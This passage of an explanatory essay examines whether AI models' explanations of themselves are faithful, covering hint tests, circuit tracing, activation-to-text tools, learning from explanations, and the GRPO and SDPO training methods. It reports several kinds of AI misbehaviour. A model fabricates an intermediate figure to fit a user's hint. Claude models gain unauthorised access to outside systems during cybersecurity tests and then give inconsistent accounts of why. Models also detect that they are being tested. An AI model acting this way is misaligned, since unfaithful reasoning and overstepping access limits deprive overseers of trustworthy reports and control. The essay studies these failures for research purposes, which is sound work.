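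Another kind of test checks whether the model needed its reasoning. Researchers shorten the chain of thought, reword it or insert a mistake into it, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same after they corrupt a crucial step, that step probably didn't produce the answer. *Lie to Me* describes such experiments on Claude models and reports that the results varied with the model and the task. A model's explanation may therefore be faithful on hard algebra but not on a factual question that it could have answered straight away.

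Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning, which weakens METR's reassurance. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A high score on a hint test in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about models from December of that year.

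### Tracing the steps inside

The second route starts from the network's *activations*, the numbers its units pass on while it processes a text. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first look for patterns with a clearer meaning, which they call *features*. One feature might be active whenever the text is about Texas.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a replacement model that approximately copies the original but does part of its computation with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they calculated which features had activated which others, removed the unimportant links and grouped similar features. This produced a diagram of the steps that may have led to the answer.

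In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A diagram of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model had gone through an intermediate step for the state. The diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

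The researchers then asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. One path inside the model estimated the size of the sum. Another dealt only with the last digits. It used features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that lead to an answer ending in 5. A sum of roughly 92 that ends in 5 has to be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

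That explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer, though a maths teacher would accept it and anyone who follows it will get the right result. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It learned the explanations from people's descriptions of carrying the 1, but had to develop its own method for calculating the answer internally.

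They also traced a case much like the hint test. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, a calculation it couldn't do mentally, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote down a cosine of about 0.8 and then multiplied it by five, as if it had worked out the cosine first. Internally, it had started from the user's 4 and chosen a cosine that would lead to it. A hint test could have shown that the user's remark affected the answer, but only the tracing showed that the model had made up the intermediate figure.

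Tracing of this kind is slow and often fails. The researchers got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams covered only a small part of what the model was doing. The addition case proves that a fluent account of a simple task can be false, but it can't show how often that happens.

### Turning activity into text

A tool that translates activations directly into sentences would be much quicker to use. One way to build it is to train a language model to answer questions about activations, which requires examples with known answers. For instance, researchers might instruct a model to play a pirate, record its activations, and train a second model to answer "pirate" when given those activations and asked about the role. *LatentQA* describes a method like this that generates approximate labels for the activations, along with matching questions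 and answers. But the training covers only facts that the researchers already know, and the interesting cases are those where nobody knows what the model is computing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train without known answers, using two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained much of the information in the activation.

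Both copies start by practising on ordinary summaries of the text that the model was reading. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, then trains the first copy to write descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. The second copy learns to reconstruct at the same time. Together they minimise the average squared error

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The score is

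1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone get the pair to about 0.3 or 0.4, and full training to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Those scores measure how well the activation can be rebuilt from its description, not whether the description is true. The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers rely on the practice with summaries, and on a penalty for straying too far from normal text, to stop the two copies from developing a private code. A description can also contain false details and still help. Given a passage about a dynasty, the tool might name a king who doesn't appear in it, but getting the dynasty right may be enough to rebuild most of the activation.

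The researchers therefore looked for independent evidence. While Claude Opus 4.6 was composing a rhyming couplet, the tool's description indicated that the model was already planning to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

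In another case, the researchers found a cause they could confirm. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a user who had written in English. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers checked the training data, they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

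Some claims can't be checked directly. For example, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, even though it hadn't written so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether such descriptions became more or less frequent as expected. They appeared more often in tests than in conversations with users, and less often when the tests were rewritten to be more realistic. The researchers also found that descriptions are more reliable when the same claim recurs across neighbouring words, and they advise reading for themes rather than details.

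Anthropic presents this method as training Claude to explain its own activations. The tool does start as a copy of Claude, but the original model doesn't become any better at answering "why". Li, Guo and colleagues try to train that ability more directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They first use existing methods to establish what a feature represents, how an internal change would affect the output and which inputs influenced an answer. They then train a model to describe these results and check its descriptions on new cases. Models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models, even more capable ones, learned to explain them. This suggests that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, but its explanations can be no more accurate than the methods that produced the answers it was trained on.

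Models also have a little of this ability without special training, according to evidence published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025. Researchers inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept in about a fifth of the trials.

Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms and now concentrates on safety work that should produce results within 18 months. A complete account has proved very hard to get, but translating a network's activity into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its live monitoring on it. The team still does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard, which seems right because the method can invent details, such as a king.

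### An inquiry into why models acted as they did

In 2026, Anthropic had to explain why Claude models had unexpectedly gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. On July 30, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have done this because they believed everything was simulated, as they had repeatedly written in their chains of thought.

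Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It conceded that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. For the new assessment, investigators read the chains of thought, inserted questions partway through copies of the record, reran the models from edited versions of it, and applied tools that read activations, including the one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed.

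The first discrepancy was in how Claude Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence. Investigators showed each piece to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them as signs of the real internet. Evidently, it could recognise such signs, but something about its situation had led it to the other interpretation.

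When interrupted just after committing itself to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems, but this share later fell almost to zero. The model also acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when the investigators described the question as a private note. If these answers reported a settled belief, they should not have depended on who would read them.

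Investigators can test a model's account of itself by editing the record and rerunning the model, essentially as Debrief did with its simulated pilots. If a belief that the world is simulated drives an action, weakening the belief should make the action rarer. At one decision point, the investigators added evidence that the systems were real. The share of chains of thought that mentioned that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. The stated belief was therefore not a sufficient explanation, though it was still relevant. When the record included a line saying outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

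The same method suggested another cause, which the model had not mentioned. A reminder of the limits of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on partly because it has already been carrying on.

A second model, which Anthropic has not released, behaved differently. It always backed off when investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the systems were real, and never when they began it with a statement that the systems were simulated. For this model, the written belief does seem to have determined what it did. It also at least partly admitted to biased reasoning in every follow-up answer, but the investigators had just told it that it was explaining away inconvenient results, and people also often agree when questioned that way.

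Evidence from inside the models was weaker. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 points in the record. At 44 of these points (19%), the activity-to-text tool gave a signal that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text suggested this. The tool also sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that this may have an innocent explanation, because the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time.

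Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It could not establish whether Mythos 5's stated confidence was genuine. The model contradicted itself under questioning, so some of its answers must have been wrong, but the investigators found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. They did not find a single root cause in its training. They relied on language models to classify much of the material and could not check every classification by hand.

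Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a little surprising, since its assessment began by retracting a conclusion drawn from chains of thought. The reruns seem to be stronger evidence because they change one thing and compare the results, although an edited record may not reproduce the original situation exactly. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, but it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with access to the records and staff.

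### People misreport their reasons too

A common reply is that people's accounts of themselves are no more accurate. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choices with reasons such as the quality of the knit. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

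This may even come about in a similar way in people and models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find that a model can report and reason with only a small part of what it represents, while far more processing happens automatically. They compare this to conscious and unconscious processing in people. If they are right, even an honest model could not report everything that influenced it.

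The reply answers anyone who demands a complete account from a machine and accepts much less from a person, but it is a poor reason to believe the machine. Banks settle a complaint of discrimination by looking at the loan officer's files and how she treated similar applicants, not by asking her whether she discriminated. People also have a lifetime's practice in judging when other people's reasons are likely to be wrong. For example, someone who describes carrying the 1 in a sum has usually done so. That practice may mislead people about a model.

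A language model's explanation is easier to test than a shopper's because the model can repeat a decision with no memory of the first one. Nisbett and Wilson could not make a shopper forget her choice and choose again with the stockings in a new order. If the model's stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's debt, the bank can resubmit her application, once with a smaller debt and once with a different postcode, and see which change gets the loan approved.

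## Learning by finding causes in an explicit model of the world

The robot arm that tried to grab a sphere with a full hand can learn from its failure once it finds the cause. How much a system can learn from one such event depends on what it already knows and whether it can search that knowledge for a cause.

### From one cup to a rule about cups

In the early 1980s, several researchers wrote programs that learned a general rule from a single example by first explaining the example. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) sets out a method that covers most of these programs. In this method, an explanation is a proof that the example belongs to the concept the program is learning.

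One of their examples is a program that learns to recognise cups. It starts with four things:

- **A definition of the concept.** A cup is anything that is liftable, stable and an open vessel. This describes what a cup does, which is no help to a camera.
- **One example.** The program has a description of a particular cup, including its colour and the fact that it belongs to Edgar.
- **A domain theory.** These are general rules about the world. A light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with a hollow that points upwards is an open vessel.
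- **A restriction on the answer.** The finished rule may mention only features that a vision system can detect, such as handles and flat bottoms.

The program first proves that Edgar's cup is a cup. The cup is light and has a handle, so it is liftable. Its flat bottom makes it stable, and its hollow makes it an open vessel. The proof does not use the cup's owner or colour, so the program can ignore both.

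It then works back through the proof from the conclusion, asking what each step needs in order to hold for any object *x*. The result is a rule:

x is light, and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow → x is a cup

In this case, working backwards only replaces the name of one cup with a variable. It does more in a second example, where a box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 stands safely on an end table. According to the domain theory, stacking is safe if the upper object is lighter than the lower one. Weight is volume times density, and an end table has a default weight of 5. The proof is that the box weighs 0.1, which is less than the table's 5.

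By working backwards, the program learns that anything is safe to stack on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. If it only replaced names with variables, it would learn only about boxes with exactly the volume and density in the example. A program that looked for similarities between examples would have to try a vast number of other relations before it found this one. Mitchell and colleagues ask, for example, why such a program shouldn't consider whether the owners of the two objects are of different sexes.

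The cup rule is still narrower than the concept of a cup. It doesn't cover a conical styrofoam cup without a handle, because the proof relied on a handle. Smadar Kedar-Cabelli proposed explaining the styrofoam cup by analogy with the first cup, then merging the two explanations into a rule that would accept either a handle or a conical shape.

### Why the theory has to be right

The program can prove only what already follows from its theory, so in one sense it learns nothing new. Mitchell and colleagues accept this but note that anyone who knows the rules of chess knows, in principle, the best way to play, and still has a great deal to learn. Their program LEX2, which solved integrals, already had the legal steps of integration but had to learn when to use them. From the single example ∫7x² dx, it deduced that moving the constant outside the integral helps for any constant times a power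 of *x*, except *x*⁻¹.

If the theory contains a false rule, the error carries over into what the program learns. Suppose a particular end table weighs only 3. The stacking rule will still allow a box that weighs 4, which is heavier than the table, because the proof, though valid, assumed a table weighing 5. The method wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't test the finished rule on further examples.

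A theory can also be too weak to prove anything. No economic theory can prove why a company's shares doubled in a year, though it may suggest that the company's cash matters and its president's middle initial doesn't. The rules of chess are strong enough to determine whether an opening move is good, but nobody could complete the proof. A theory may also contradict itself. If the program assumes that an end table's weight is 5 but also knows its volume and density, it can calculate a different weight. Mitchell and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a learner to start with a good enough theory for most real tasks.

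ANALOGY, by Patrick Winston and colleagues, had no general rules, only a collection of familiar objects with notes on what caused what. It explained that a cup was stable because of its flat bottom by comparing it to a brick. The comparison made the explanation plausible but did not prove it, and ANALOGY assumed that what held for the brick would hold for everything. Michael Lebowitz's UNIMEM first looked for patterns in the voting records of members of Congress, such as midwesterners voting for farm subsidies, and then tried to explain them, since patterns it could explain were less likely to be coincidences.

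In *Explanation-Based Learning* (1986), DeJong and Mooney listed six problems with the framework and proposed another method. One of their main complaints was that the framework handled learning from observation poorly. A learner that must build its theory from observation, and correct that theory when it is wrong, needs a different design.

### AERA's two-sided models

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, builds its own models of the world. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson designed it with researchers from several European institutions. According to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, it starts from a "seed", a small amount of code written by its designers, and adds models as it gains experience. The version in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) began with a short list of the kinds of things that exist, a few built-in goals and a few initial models. It learned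 complex tasks by observation. In a demonstration Rörbeck describes, it watched two people talk and learned to take part in a simulated television interview.

AERA stores what it knows in a large number of very small models, each with a left pattern and a right pattern. If the left pattern occurs, the model predicts the right one. AERA can also reason from right to left. If the right pattern has occurred, the left one may have caused it, and if the right pattern is a goal, the left one may be a way to achieve it. This is abduction, so the result is only a hypothesis.

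Each direction has its own calculation. For a model of moving the hand, they would be:

forwards: new position = old position + distance

backwards: distance = desired position − current position

Three of the models in Rörbeck's robot-arm example look like this in plain words:

| Left side | Right side |
|---|---|
| The hand receives the command to grab | The hand is holding the object |
| The hand and the object are in the same place, and the hand is empty | The grab model applies to this hand and this object |
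| The hand receives the command to release | The hand is empty |

The second model is about the first and specifies the conditions under which a grab will work, including an empty hand. While the arm is holding the cube, the left side of the second model doesn't match, so AERA has no reason to predict that a grab will succeed. This is the explanation the onlooker wanted for the failed grab.

AERA plans by running the models backwards from its goal:

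1. The goal is for the sphere to be at position 15.
2. To move the sphere, the hand has to be holding it, and to grab it, the hand has to be where the sphere is. This gives a subgoal: the hand at position 0.
3. The hand is at position 25, and 0 − 25 = −25, so the command is to move by −25.

The hand must also release the cube before it can grab the sphere. Once it has the sphere, a move of 15 completes the task. AERA simulates several such chains in every time frame and commits to the most promising one. Anyone who asks why the arm moved by −25 can follow the chain from the command back to the goal.

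Rörbeck demonstrates this in a viewer, a separate program that displays AERA's records. A user can select the prediction that the hand will be empty and find the release command and the model that led to it. MYCIN's HOW command gave doctors much the same kind of explanation, but AERA can also create its own models.

The demonstration leaves most of the explaining to the user, who has to choose what to look up and interpret the answer. Rörbeck describes the viewer's explanations as shallow, and says only that it is "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to explain itself if it had that goal. The thesis shows that AERA keeps the right kind of record for self-explanation, but doesn't show it learning to explain itself.

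### Learning from a failed prediction

If AERA had not yet learned that the hand must be empty, it would wrongly predict that the grab would work. The 2013 version learned only when a prediction failed or when it reached a goal unexpectedly. OpenAERA also describes higher-level models that explain why other models failed to predict something. To explain the failed grab, such a model would have to identify the full hand from among the possible causes.

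Working out which earlier steps or conditions were responsible for a result is called *credit assignment*, and most learning systems go about it quite differently. Take a simple learner that predicts whether a grab will succeed by adding up weights for the conditions it observes. Suppose it gives 0.5 to being at the sphere, 0.5 to the grab command and 0 to a full hand. It predicts 1, meaning success. The grab fails, which counts as 0, so the error is −1. The learner then changes the weight of every condition that was present:

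new weight = old weight + step size × error

With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers the weight of every feature that was present, whether or not it caused the failure, and the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1. The learner now predicts that a grab with a *free* hand will score only 0.8, although there is no evidence that free hands are a problem. Its predictions will be right only after enough attempts of both kinds, when the weights settle at 0.5, 0.5 and −1.

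A learner that can find the cause of a failure may need to fail only once, but it can also settle on the wrong cause. If AERA attributed the failure to the sphere's weight rather than its full hand, it would avoid heavy objects and keep trying to grab light ones with a full hand. To correct the mistake, it would have to make further predictions from the weight hypothesis and see them fail. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AERA depended entirely on observation, so it presumably had to wait for an event that would separate the two hypotheses. Its developers had also tried "motor babbling", in which the system starts learning by making more or less random movements. Such movements will eventually include an attempt to grab something light with a full hand, which would test the weight hypothesis.

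AERA's developers claim, among other things, that it handles novelty better than contemporary AI systems. The television interview and the robot arm show that the design can work, but neither is a comparison with another kind of learner.

### The explanation hypothesis

Thórisson argues that every general learner has to do something like this, whatever its design. His *explanation hypothesis* concerns learners that have no teacher and are not restricted to a fixed set of topics. The argument goes roughly as follows:

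1. Such a learner meets things that its designers did not foresee, so it has to create new knowledge about them.
2. It sees only a small part of the world at any time, so its new knowledge is partial and much of it may be wrong. It must treat what it has learned as hypotheses that it can revise.
3. To form sensible hypotheses, it has to draw on what it already knows. Nobody can work out in advance which parts of that knowledge will be relevant to something new, so the learner has to find reasons for choosing some parts over others.
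4. Some of its hypotheses will conflict. It is learning successfully only if, on average, the conflicts become fewer.
5. To reduce them, it has to weigh the arguments for and against each hypothesis in the light of experience. A coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.
6. General learning without a teacher therefore requires explanation.

In the robot's case, two competing hypotheses are that the hand was full and that the sphere was too heavy. If the arm lifted the same sphere yesterday, the robot has an argument for the first hypothesis and against the second.

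Thórisson also concludes that a general learner must reason, know about causes and effects, and build large models out of small ones. It needs *reflection* too, the ability to inspect its own knowledge and how it came by it. In the abstract of his paper, he is firm that general machine intelligence will need both reflection and an *explicit* representation of causal relations.

Thórisson writes in a footnote to the third step that the evidence and the arguments may be implicit, as long as they exist in some form. An argument is implicit if a system behaves as though it had weighed the evidence, without storing the reasons where it could look them up. If implicit arguments are enough for learning, his premises don't show that a learner must represent causes explicitly or be able to inspect them.

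Thórisson argues that a learner that keeps revising its knowledge must be able to compare and change one piece at a time, so the knowledge must come in separable pieces. This seems at least partly right, but knowledge can have separable pieces without being a set of explicit causal models. For example, the Texas features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku were a separable piece, but researchers had to put considerable effort into finding them.

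### What would count against it

Thórisson argues that any process that uses evidence to prefer one hypothesis over another is functionally equivalent to reasoning, however it works inside. This is his reply to the objection that a learner might manage without reasoning. He describes judging between hypotheses in this way as essentially one definition of abduction, which he equates with explanation.

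On this broad reading, the hypothesis is close to true by definition. Learning means improving with experience, and a system can hardly do that unless experience supports some of its guesses more than others. Even the simple learner that spread the blame for the failed grab would qualify, because it moves towards weights that predict better, though nobody would normally say that it had explained anything.

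Some researchers do use the word almost this broadly. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, discuss agents whose knowledge consists of a great many predictions, such as whether a robot will bump into something if it keeps walking forwards. Each prediction estimates the total of some future signal, with later values counting for less:

G = C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …

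Here C₁ is the signal at the next step, C₂ is the one after that, and γ is usually a number between 0 and 1. The agent can also monitor how much its estimates vary, how unexpected its errors are, and how large its step size is. Kearney and colleagues call it self-explanation when an agent takes such measurements into account in choosing what to do. A robot can use them to recognize that it should not rely on a prediction, and even to detect a broken sensor, but they don't give the reason the prediction failed.

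Thórisson's treatment of animals has the same weakness. A rabbit learns to find its way through a forest and avoid danger, though rabbits are "not known for explaining anything". He concludes that it must be using internal explanations that it cannot use for any other purpose. He may be right, but he suggests no way to distinguish such a rabbit from one that learns without internal explanations.

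A narrower, bolder reading is that a general learner must hold explicit models of causes and be able to inspect them. Neural networks look like counterexamples. AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without storing explicit causal models. Language models have learned to translate, write programs and answer medical questions, mostly by predicting text.

Thórisson answers that such networks are not general learners in his sense. Their developers switch learning off after one long training session, so the networks don't keep adding to and correcting their knowledge. They also can't single out one piece of it to evaluate. He allows that some future network might do these things, but expects that it would need significant changes along the lines he describes.

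This answer is reasonable for AlphaZero, which can learn only games whose rules it has, but less convincing for language models. Their weights usually stay fixed after release, but that is partly a choice by the companies that run them, and it doesn't show that a network could not learn continuously. If a network did learn continuously, and Thórisson counted whatever went on inside it as implicit explanation, he would be returning to the broad reading. The hypothesis needs a test that could show it to be false, such as a way to establish that a learner is not explaining.

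Thórisson also answers several objections to his definitions. To the objection that arguments require absolute truth, which no learner in the physical world can have, he replies that he judges arguments by their usefulness. For example, the statement that flamingos are pink because of what they eat is good if changing their diet changes their colour. Another objection is that he assumes a "language of thought", a controversial idea in philosophy. He accepts it only in the very loose sense that thinking follows rules of some kind. He considers the objections "rather effortlessly deflected", which seems true of the ones about definitions but not of the one about neural networks. He leaves the empirical work for later.

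Others have since argued for similar requirements in language models. In *Causal Reflection with Language Models* (2025), Aryan and Liu propose an agent that compares its predictions with its observations, generates hypotheses about the cause of any mismatch and revises its model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a system's improvements to itself can build on one another only if the system can refer to itself. An agent like Aryan and Liu's might well learn better than current ones, but that would show only that explanation is useful to a learner, whereas Thórisson claims that it is necessary.

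Usefulness is much easier to measure. Researchers can take two groups of similar learners, have one group produce explanations, and give both the same test. Psychologists have done this with people for decades, and researchers have begun to do it with neural networks.

### People who explain things to themselves

In 1989, the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues published a study of students who thought aloud while working through examples from a physics textbook. The students who later solved more problems had explained more of the steps to themselves. Good students may simply explain more, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues prompted some schoolchildren to explain each sentence of a passage about blood circulation, while others read the passage twice. The children prompted to explain learned more.

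A 2018 meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments, covering 69 comparisons from 64 research reports, according to Education Research Report's *Self-explanation prompts are a potentially powerful intervention* (2018). The average effect was g = 0.55, which means the difference between the two groups' average scores was 0.55 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who received prompts did better than about 71% of those who did not.

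The benefit depended on the task. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) gives an average of 0.79 for studying a text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples. It also varied with what the prompt asked for:

| What the prompt asked learners to do | Average effect (g) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualise | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain | 0.68 | 12 |
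| Justify to another person | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justify | 0.42 | 20 |
| Reflect on their own thinking | 0.19 | 3 |

Prompts to explain had a larger average effect than prompts to justify, perhaps because people can justify an answer without learning anything new about it. But the studies also differed in their tasks and learners, so the type of prompt may not be the reason. The low average effect for reflection does not support Thórisson's emphasis on it, but three studies are too few to draw a conclusion, and prompting a student to reflect is very different from having a system inspect its own models.

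In mathematics, the gains are more modest. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found that prompting learners to explain the material to themselves produced a small to moderate improvement in tests taken immediately afterwards, including on problems they had not practised. The evidence for lessons in ordinary classrooms was weaker, and in some studies prompting made no difference or did harm.

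In these experiments, simply asking people to explain often improved what they learned, which shows that people don't always use their ability to explain. The experiments can't show that explanation is necessary for learning, because people who received no prompts also learned something and may have been explaining things to themselves silently.

Explaining can also make people generalise too far, as Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder reported in 2013. Participants learned to sort artefacts into categories in one experiment and people in another. When a broad pattern covered most of the items but had exceptions, participants who had to explain why each item belonged to its category learned less well than those who did not. Explaining had encouraged them to look for a pattern that covered everything, so they held on to the broad one and neglected the exceptions.

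Mitchell's programs would have the same trouble with an end table that is lighter than usual. They accept the general rule because they have proved it, and nothing triggers them to check it again. AERA has some protection, because an exception produces a failed prediction, which triggers learning. But this works only if AERA encounters the exception and can still operate afterward. That may be acceptable for an arm that drops a sphere, but it is much less so for a system that prescribes digitalis.

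## Explanations as a training signal for neural networks

The simple learner that spread the blame for a failed grab had only three conditions to choose from. A language model writing a computer program may produce a thousand *tokens* (words or pieces of words generated one at a time) and then receive only the signal that the program failed. Perhaps only one token was wrong, but that signal doesn't show which.

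A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does not try to find it. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. Every token in attempt *i* then gets the same value, its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the group

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so every token in a failed program gets an advantage of −0.25, even in the lines that were correct. As with the failed grab, these errors average out only over many attempts. If all eight programs fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

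An explanation of the failure could narrow down what caused it. An agent can store such explanations as text and reread them later without changing its weights. The methods in this section change the weights so that the network does better without the explanation in its input.

### Learning to predict the explanation

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) put agents in simulated rooms with four objects and rewarded them for picking the odd one out. In one room, one object is green and the others are purple. The features that don't matter come in pairs, such as two pentagons and two triangles, so an agent has to compare all four objects to find the unique one.

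During training, the environment also generated short sentences. Some described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and others explained, after the agent chose, why its choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences as an extra output. Its predictions and actions relied on the same internal layers, so learning to predict the sentences also changed the representations it used to choose actions. The researchers did not tell the agent how to use the sentences and gave it none during testing.

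With explanations, agents solved the task more than 90% of the time, both in a flat world seen from above and in a 3D world seen through the agent's eyes. Without them, agents partly learned the flat version and stayed near chance in 3D. Agents without explanations still did poorly when they had to reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, so extra information alone was not enough.

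In another experiment, the target was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could get every reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, a different object was the odd one out for each feature. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. This is impressive, but it also shows how much depends on the explainer, since the researchers could steer an agent to any of three rules that fitted the rewards equally well.

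In the most ambitious experiment, the agent had a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. Only one of these features determined the reward in each episode, and the agent was not told which. It had three trials to make an object unique in some way, pick it and see whether a reward followed. A fourth trial, without the wand, offered ten times the reward. Agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments and use the results, while those trained without them could not learn the task.

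The explanations helped most when they described what the agent was doing. Sentences about other things in the room helped much less, and sentences from other rooms did not help at all. Giving an agent the explanations as input, instead of having it predict them, also did not help, probably because a network can ignore an input more easily than something it has to produce.

These results come from one family of tasks, with two to five training runs per condition. Lampinen and colleagues also mention earlier work on language tasks that found no improvement from training models to predict explanations. Unlike Thórisson, they do not claim that explanations are necessary for learning, and they expect that an agent could learn most of their tasks from enough data.

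Something similar does work for language models. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a much larger model critique a small model's answers, then trained the small model both to predict the critiques and to earn rewards. On logic puzzles about who is lying, the small model's first-attempt accuracy reached 88.0%, compared with 37.3% when it was trained on rewards alone, using GRPO. The gain was much smaller in competition mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 56.7%.

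In a second method, the small model revised its answer after reading the critique, and training then made it more likely to give the revised answer straight away. This method also beat GRPO in every task. It did worse when the researchers told the model only whether its answer was correct, so the content of the critique mattered.

### Going back over an attempt

Song and colleagues needed a critic and a second answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published a method in January 2026 that needs neither. They call it Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), and it works like this:

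1. The model attempts a problem.
2. The environment returns feedback in words, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The same model goes through its original attempt again, this time with the feedback in its prompt. It writes nothing new. It only calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without feedback, towards those it had with feedback.

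In their example, someone asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so only the `+ 1` is wrong. With the feedback in its prompt, the model gives most of its original tokens about the same probability as before. It changes the probabilities at the end of the range, even though nobody has shown it a corrected function.

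The advantage of a token *y* at position *t* is

A = log [ P(y | problem, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(y | problem, earlier tokens) ]

Here are some illustrative numbers, with a GRPO column for a failed attempt in the group of eight described earlier:

| Possible token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.25 |
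| `+` after `n` | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.08 | −0.25 |
| `)` after `n`, which the model did not write | 0.1 | 0.8 | +2.08 | none |

GRPO penalizes `return` as much as the plus sign. SDPO doesn't penalize `return`, and it also gives credit to a token that would have been better. In practice, it computes this credit for the 100 tokens with the highest probability under the model at each position.

All these adjustments follow from a single quantity that training tries to reduce, the sum over positions of

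KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

where *p* is the model's distribution over next tokens without feedback and *q* its distribution with feedback. The sum is zero only if the two agree everywhere. Each update treats *q* as fixed, since otherwise the model could also close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

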